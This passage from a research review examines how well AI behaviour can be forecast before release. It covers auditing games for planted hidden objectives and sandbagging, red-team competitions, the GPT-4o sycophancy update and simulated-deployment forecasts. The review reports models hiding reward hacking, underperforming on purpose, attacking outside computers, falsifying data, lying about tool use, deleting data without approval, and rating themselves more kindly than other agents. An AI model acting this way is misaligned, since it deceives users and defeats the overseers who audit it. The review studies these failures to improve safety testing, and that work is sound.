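A language model can read a description of an agent and a shift and, in seconds, estimate the probability that the shift will break the agent. This costs much less than an expert panel and can be repeated for hundreds of shifts. Researchers have mostly tested such forecasts on how a change in training will alter a model's behaviour. Far fewer studies bear on forecasts of how a trained agent will perform when its surroundings change, which is what someone judging distribution shifts needs to know.

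### Forecasting the side effects of training

Hunter and colleagues, whose drift baseline appeared earlier, ran the closest test. They chose 24 traits, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and caring about animals, and tried to strengthen each one in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used four methods, though not every model received all four: a system prompt telling the model to show the trait, eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 such answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score for the trait as the reward.

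The judge, another language model, scored answers to at least 100 test questions per trait from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted each score *s* to

ln((*s* + 0.5)/(100.5 − *s*)),

averaged the results, and subtracted the model's average from before the intervention. Dividing by the standard deviation of the converted scores gives the spillover onto that trait. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale. Before the division, a rise from 50 to 59 counts as 0.36 and a rise from 90 to 99 as 2.04.

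Some of the spillover would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning on cooperative answers raised the models' willingness to help with harmful requests by 0.84 on average, and fine-tuning them to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10.

Claude Opus 5.5 then forecast the spillover from fine-tuning. It could read the trait definitions, the test questions and the judge's instructions, but not the results. The table compares its forecasts with those from other methods.

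| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| System prompt on the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift (average effect of training toward other traits) | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same model | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, best instructions | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on data chosen to teach no trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
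| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |

Fine-tuning a model on nothing in particular predicted the results about as well as Claude did after reading the whole test. The comparison is slightly uneven, because Claude's forecasts also covered some runs that weakened a trait, and Claude made one set of forecasts for all three models. Giving Claude a theory of how models generalize did not help. Its correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35 across the theories, and no theory clearly beat an instruction to use intuition.

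The models also showed no special ability to predict how fine-tuning would change them. Each of the three predicted whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not change another. Qwen3.5-9B predicted the right direction 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude.

Hunter and colleagues analysed the errors in the forecast based on human psychology, which Claude also produced. Where it predicted a sizeable effect, the typical real effect was 63% as large. It also missed some large effects. For example, training a model to sound certain lowered its agreeableness by 2.2, but the forecast was about zero. For cooperation, it predicted several effects in the wrong direction, because cooperative people tend to be kind but the fine-tuned models became harsher.

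### Small trials against judgment

The system prompt is the most useful method in that table for a team with little money. It requires only a sentence of instructions and a run of the tests, with no training, and it predicted the effects of fine-tuning much better than Claude's reasoning did. Putting examples in the prompt also requires no training, but how well it predicted fine-tuning depended on the model. The correlation was 0.67 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.16 for the ordinary version. A team would have to fine-tune on a few traits first to find out whether its trial predicts the results well.

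Two other studies suggest that measuring the model works better than reading about the training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four base models toward single values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then measured the effect on 66 values. The similarity between two values' written descriptions barely predicted how far training on one shifted the other (rank correlation 0.05). The similarity between the model's internal activations when it acted on each value was a better predictor (0.45). However, the study compared the descriptions mechanically, and a model that reasoned about them might have done better.

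*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies training data that seems harmless but shifts a model's preferences. After fine-tuning on one such dataset, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. Neither GPT-4o nor a keyword filter had found anything suspicious in the data beforehand. To forecast such shifts, the researchers averaged the model's activations on the data and added that average to its activations while it answered test questions. This took about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning, but forecast a rise to only 22% for Reagan. The forecast was close for pandas (25.8% forecast, 30.0% actual) and wrong for New York City, where it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0% and the actual figure fell to 3.4%. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added signal and reported the best result, which makes the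 method look more accurate.

### Choosing the better of two research ideas

Language models forecast better when they have learned from past outcomes. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave forecasters descriptions of two research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and asked which would win on more benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers. Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, with a search for related papers. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the search excluded papers from after that date.

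For comparison, 25 researchers in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each pair. They judged pairs in their own areas and spent about nine minutes per judgment.

| Forecaster | Correct, of 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best expert on each topic, picked afterwards | 27 (60.0%) |
| Fine-tuned system | 29 (64.4%) |

A lead of seven pairs out of 45 could partly be luck. The experts did not beat a coin flip, which is less surprising after the A/B tests described earlier, though these experts agreed with each other much less than the people in those tests did. Each voted with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had flipped coins.

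The system was right on 77% of all 1,585 pairs. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning scored 51.9% with the same search results, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues asked every model about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%, so the untuned models may have had a little more skill than their scores suggest.

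The improvement came from training on the outcomes themselves. When Wen and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to correct answers, accuracy was about 48%. They suspect that when a model performs near chance, its reasoning is often unsound even when its answer is right. The starting model also mattered, since the same outcome data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

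A fine-tuned model might have learned to pick whichever idea sounds newer or more elaborate. Wen and colleagues checked for this by comparing accuracy on pairs where the newer or longer idea won with accuracy on pairs where it lost, and by adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. Accuracy changed little. The model was 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas, compared with 77% on published ones. Papers mostly report methods that worked, so pairs taken from them may be easier than the choices a laboratory faces.

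### What a record of past results adds

In 2026 several groups tested how much of this benefit comes from the records. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on about 497,000 machine-learning programs and their printed output. For new programs, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models that were only prompted.

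The small model predicted a program's final score to within 5% in 78.1% of cases, compared with 18.6% for the best prompted model. But the new programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs, and copying the score of the most similar past program came within 5% in 55.6% of cases. Much of what the small model learned must therefore have been which scores are normal for each task.

Records can also go in the prompt instead of being used for fine-tuning, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected 2,653 results from nine research settings and had Claude Opus 5 rank untested changes by how much each would help. Including earlier results from the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate comparison limited to pretraining, including results from other settings raised it from 0.63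 to 0.73.

In one setting, the same study compared 13 language models, and the worst model with records scored higher (0.64) than the best model without them (0.62). Without records, raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to maximum increased its correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it records increased the correlation to 0.89 even at the lowest effort.

Records from other settings can also mislead. Variants of the Muon optimizer had mostly helped in those settings, so a simple method that averages similar cases predicted a gain in a setting that already used Muon. The change did harm instead. Claude Opus 5 predicted the harm almost exactly without any records.

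Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested 11 language models on 682 real training runs. They gave the models the first 20% of a run's curve, with the run's settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The skill score is 0 for repeating the last value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On smooth loss curves, the best model scored 0.66, barely above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting program that had no description of the experiment. On noisy reward curves from reinforcement learning, the best model scored 0.43 and the program 0.13. Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%. But no method, with or without a language model, reliably identified the runs that would eventually fail. This is discouraging for forecasting breaks, because a method can have a small average error and still miss every failure.

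### Size, direction and confidence

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five current models could predict a machine-learning program's new score after a change to the program. It used 269 changes, about half of them meant to lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in outcomes (*R*² = 0.49). Accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's *R*² was 0.94 for classifying toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 to 0.02.

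Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. For each standard deviation of real change, Opus 5.5 predicted 0.61. But any imperfect forecaster will look too cautious when judged by this slope, since the largest outcomes are partly due to things nobody could foresee. A user has the forecast and wants to estimate the outcome, so the average real change per unit of predicted change is more useful. This is *R*² divided by the slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80 for Opus 5.5, so shrinking its large predictions by about a fifth should make them more accurate. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models. Real effects were also smaller than forecast in the spillover study.

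*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how close such forecasts come to the limit set by noise. It mainly tests how well a model chooses experiments, and there Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 of the experiments, given each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores. Predicting the last score again gave an error of 0.61, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.56. Rerunning experiments with new random seeds showed that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of about 0.21. The best models' error was about halfway between 0.61 and 0.21.

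Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest human researchers first measured how much identical runs varied, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. A model that rarely repeats experiments could easily mistake a lucky robot trial for a real effect.

A forecast is more useful if its stated confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau et al., 2026) found that models correctly answered 14–26% of 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, while human experts were right about 20% of the time. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, but the models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they said they were. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and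 Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest.

Training on outcomes may help here too. Ko and colleagues trained a small model that starts by predicting whether a program will crash and with what error. They used the probability the model gave to that prediction as its confidence. All the model's predictions were more accurate when this probability was higher, so the researchers actually ran programs mainly when confidence was low. This saved computing time without much loss in the quality of the results.

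### Forecasting a finished model

None of these studies involves an agent that stays the same while its surroundings change. Two others come closer because they involve predicting how a finished model will behave on different tasks or in different conditions.

Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, had GPT-5 predict how GPT-4 and GPT-4o would score on benchmarks from only a description of each task and how the test was run. On results from 2025 papers, GPT-5's mean absolute error was 14.8 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students made 140 predictions with an error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, especially when the actual difference was large. With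 an error of about 15 points, a forecast can't be used to tell whether a model will stay above a minimum score unless the forecast is far from that minimum.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of ranking shifts by harm. It reports nine behavioural tests on 12 model configurations, with conditions varied within each test. In one test, a user pushed back against a model's correct answers to exam questions, and the conditions were the subjects of the questions. A forecaster had to predict how often the model would give in on each subject. Four of the nine tests had the model act as an agent. One measured misuse of tools under pressure, two measured whether the model broke a policy it had to follow, and one measured the model's own harmful behaviour.

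The table gives the average correlation between forecast and measured rates.

| Source of the forecast | All nine tests | Tool misuse | Policy test 1 | Policy test 2 | Agentic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 | 0.43 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
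| Measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Trials in invented scenarios | 0.14 | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and it introduced a flattering bias. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour could improve its narrow self-predictions, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it was before fine-tuning.

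Earlier research had suggested that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to predict their own answers did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same answers. Critics replied that any model is better at predicting models similar to it, and that it is most similar to itself. The dispute hardly matters to a forecaster, because an outside model that read the same record of past behaviour did better than the model itself, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19.

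Measurements of other models gave the best forecasts overall, as they did for fine-tuning. They helped less on the agent tests and were useless on one policy test. Models differed most on the policy tests, which made measurements of other models less informative there. The forecasting models were also given only the opening situation of each agent task, and much can happen after that.

The last row also shows that small trials don't always give the better forecast. Over all nine tests, running the model in invented scenarios predicted its behaviour worse than showing it the real test items and asking about agents in general. The invented scenarios did better on policy test 2 and on agentic misalignment, where they gave the best forecast of any method. Neither approach worked on policy test 1. A system prompt may work better as a trial because the team can use it with the real test questions,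 while an invented scenario may not resemble the real one.

None of these studies asked a language model for the probability that each shift on a list would break a particular agent, and none involved a robot. The study proposed earlier for roboticists would also suit language models if the trials were unpublished. It could compare forecasts made with and without earlier agents' results in the prompt, since records helped so much in the experiments on training.

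## What red teams and audits found and missed

Before releasing a language model, developers usually have people try to make it misbehave, which is called red teaming. Some also have auditors look for goals or habits that nobody intended the model to have. These testers' reports are in effect forecasts of what users will encounter. Testers find some problems, others appear only after release, and sometimes the developer releases the model despite a problem that testers noticed. These records cover the shift from testing to real use in language models, some of them acting as agents.

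### A hidden goal and four teams

Nobody can count the natural flaws that auditors miss in a model, because the total is unknown. An auditing game solves this by having one team plant a flaw in a model while others, who don't know what it is, try to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning high scores in ways the trainers did not intend. The researchers instilled it partly by training the model on documents describing the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The game also included no harmless models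 as decoys, so it could not measure how often the teams would raise false alarms.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't play the same auditing game again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI auditor instead. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, deferring to users who are wrong and subtly favouring Russia's interests. For each behaviour, they trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on conversations that demonstrated it and another on documents that described it. They then trained two versions of each copy not to confess to the behaviour, one with a weaker method and one with a stronger method, which made 56 models.

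The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any of the ten was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of three other prompting tools | 34.5–35.0% |
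| Chat and one of those three tools, with a second model writing varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Access to the models' internal workings helped only with the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. Five tools that read or altered activations raised average success on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools lowered average success by three or four percentage points on models that received the stronger training.

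The auditor's success depended as much on how the flaw was trained into the model as on the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who tested the tools only on the easiest group would have greatly overestimated how well they work.

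Reading the Petri summaries also changed where the auditor looked. It found the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 37 of 64, down from 60. With the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. A human auditor who read the summaries might also ask fewer questions and focus them on Petri's ideas.

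One model's planted behaviour was to grow more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. The summaries for that model plainly described this, but the auditor mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice.

These success rates are generous because an auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty, and every model had something wrong with it. An auditor of a real model also has to decide whether anything is wrong.

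### Adding decoys

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested that decision at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which scored well on certain tests only if the prompt contained a password. The password restored their scores, so the organizers could prove that these two were underperforming. The other three were harmless, but the team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

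The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accusing all three harmless ones of sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two right, one fewer than if they had called all five harmless.

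A single team and five models can't establish an error rate. But the false alarms show why a benchmark needs some models without the flaw. If every model has it, an auditor can do well by treating any oddity as a sign of the flaw, and that approach does badly in a test like this one, where some models don't have it.

The two studies disagree about whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues think theirs may be easier, because narrow training changes a small and recognizable part of a model's internal workings. Taylor and colleagues think theirs may be harder, because a team trained the models specifically to evade detection. Both could be right, since the first set of flaws was built for variety and the second to defeat a particular group of auditors. Planted flaws also have a short description that a judge can check a guess against, whereas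 a natural flaw may be a matter of degree, and people may not agree on what to call it until it has caused trouble.

### The GPT-4o update

A natural flaw of this kind reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

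Before release, the model did well on most of the company's standard tests, including those of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said it "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the release process included no test for it, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

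OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague unease. It went with the numbers, and now calls this "the wrong call".

The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy. People often prefer agreeable answers, so a more sycophantic model might well get higher approval. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Reviewing changes one at a time would miss such a combined effect, as would a hazard analysis that considers only single deviations.

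The testers' warning can't be scored as a prediction because they named no behaviour, gave no probability and did not describe what users would experience. OpenAI had made other major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and the account does not mention how often testers had felt uneasy about one that then caused no trouble. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease carried no information about this one. The company has since said that it will let such concerns block a release and will test for sycophancy.

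Warning signs may also have come before a later failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is about OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while attempting cybersecurity tests.

### More testers and independent teams

A larger group might catch faults that a few experts overlook. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes three large public exercises, including a Singapore-led test of bias across nine countries and an American pilot in late 2024 in which participants tried to elicit as many violations as possible from three models.

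*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger competition, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models, acting as agents, to break their rules. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Yet for most models, ten queries were enough to produce nearly all the kinds of violation the organizers targeted. As with an automated search, neither figure measures how often ordinary users would see violations.

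A count of successes also does not show how many weaknesses remain, since thousands of them may exploit the same one. The overlap between independent teams is more useful for this. If one team finds *a* distinct failures, another finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the estimated total is

*a* × *b*/*m*.

Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated captures, and the same formula can estimate how many failures two red teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

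Calculating it requires teams to examine the same model in the same range of situations, which outside testers seldom do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. OpenAI and the institute both tested whether Astra would attack computers outside its assignment when it was stuck on a very difficult cybersecurity task. Astra never did so in OpenAI's test, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. In the institute's simulation, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%.

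The two situations differed in their details. The institute had made it look as if internet access had been switched on by accident, and the task description did not mention whether Astra could use it. When the description more explicitly ruled out the internet, runs with such actions fell to 2 of 500. The wording of the instructions therefore affected how often Astra took such actions, and OpenAI's result of zero would have been a poor forecast for the institute's version. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, so it is also unclear how well either result predicts its behavior on a real network.

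Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and at the highest reasoning setting Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

### Predicted and observed rates

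A list of failures gives little idea of how often each will happen after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast those rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply from each and had the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

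The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies. Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
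| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, including retrospective forecasts for earlier models. With an error of that size, a true rate of 10 would be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking. Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous direction.

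The method was better at predicting direction. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which the rate of one kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen for their difficulty, did so in seven. However, nine of the 13 cases came from the two earlier releases, and the researchers made those forecasts after the fact.

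The forecasts for GPT-5.4 did not clearly beat the assumption that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score, a form of log loss, was slightly worse. When a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Excluding just one behaviour, fabricated facts, would have given the forecasts the better average.

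Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and revised them on 20 April, after it. They did not look at the outcomes until 21 April, so the revised forecasts avoided hindsight about the results, but they came too late to inform the release decision. At first, the revised forecasts seemed more accurate on average than assuming no change. That advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected a copying error, which had put the previous model's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7.

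The researchers also separated the error caused by a shift in users' conversations from the error caused by an unrealistic simulation. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users wrote between releases caused fairly little error. The researchers then tested a bigger shift by starting from WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Neither test covers a sudden change such as a new tool, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would work for one.

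The simulation might also catch new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers audited a simulated GPT-5.1 release after the behaviour had already appeared in users' conversations. They report that the audit would have found it before the release. This is one example, and the behaviour was fairly common. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

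Later forecasts have been difficult to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would count as harassment, but cautioned that such estimates sometimes have significant biases. Less than three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company had changed its simulation too much to test the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. The new forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 in 100,000, but when OpenAI simulated both models in the same way, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the apparent improvement therefore seems to come from the change in how OpenAI measured it. Developers need to keep the old procedure until they have checked the forecasts they made with it.

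The GPT-5.6 card also forecast a change in the model's behavior as a coding agent. In simulations based on employees' work, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took serious actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. The company saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use. The agreement is encouraging, but some of the simulated tasks came from employees' work with a nearly finished version of the same model, so the forecast was not made entirely in advance.

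### What the records leave out

Developers choose which tests and incidents to publish. They have more reason to explain a failure that users have already noticed, like the GPT-4o update, than one that testers caught privately or a warning about a failure that never happened. Published cases therefore can't show how often warnings are correct or how often failures are preceded by a warning.

Red teams tend to report what they found without saying what they had expected to find. A team that predicted three failures and found all three has shown more foresight than one that tried a thousand things and reported the three that worked, but their reports could look the same. Testers could fix this by registering their forecasts beforehand and reporting unsuccessful attempts.

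Repairs also make it harder to judge whether a warning was accurate. When someone reports a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, OpenAI reproduces it, fixes the weakness and tests again. If the repair works, users never see the failure, and an accurate warning looks like a false alarm. To learn how often the failure would have occurred, a developer could keep a copy of the unrepaired model and run it privately on a sample of real conversations after release, the way Williams and colleagues simulate new models.

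A test built from older models' failures is also biased in favor of new models. One of GPT-6 Astra's safety tests used prompts that attack programs had written to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on it. To make the comparison more informative, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training. A model that scores high on a fixed set of attacks may still fail once people look for new ones, as the defended Go programs did.
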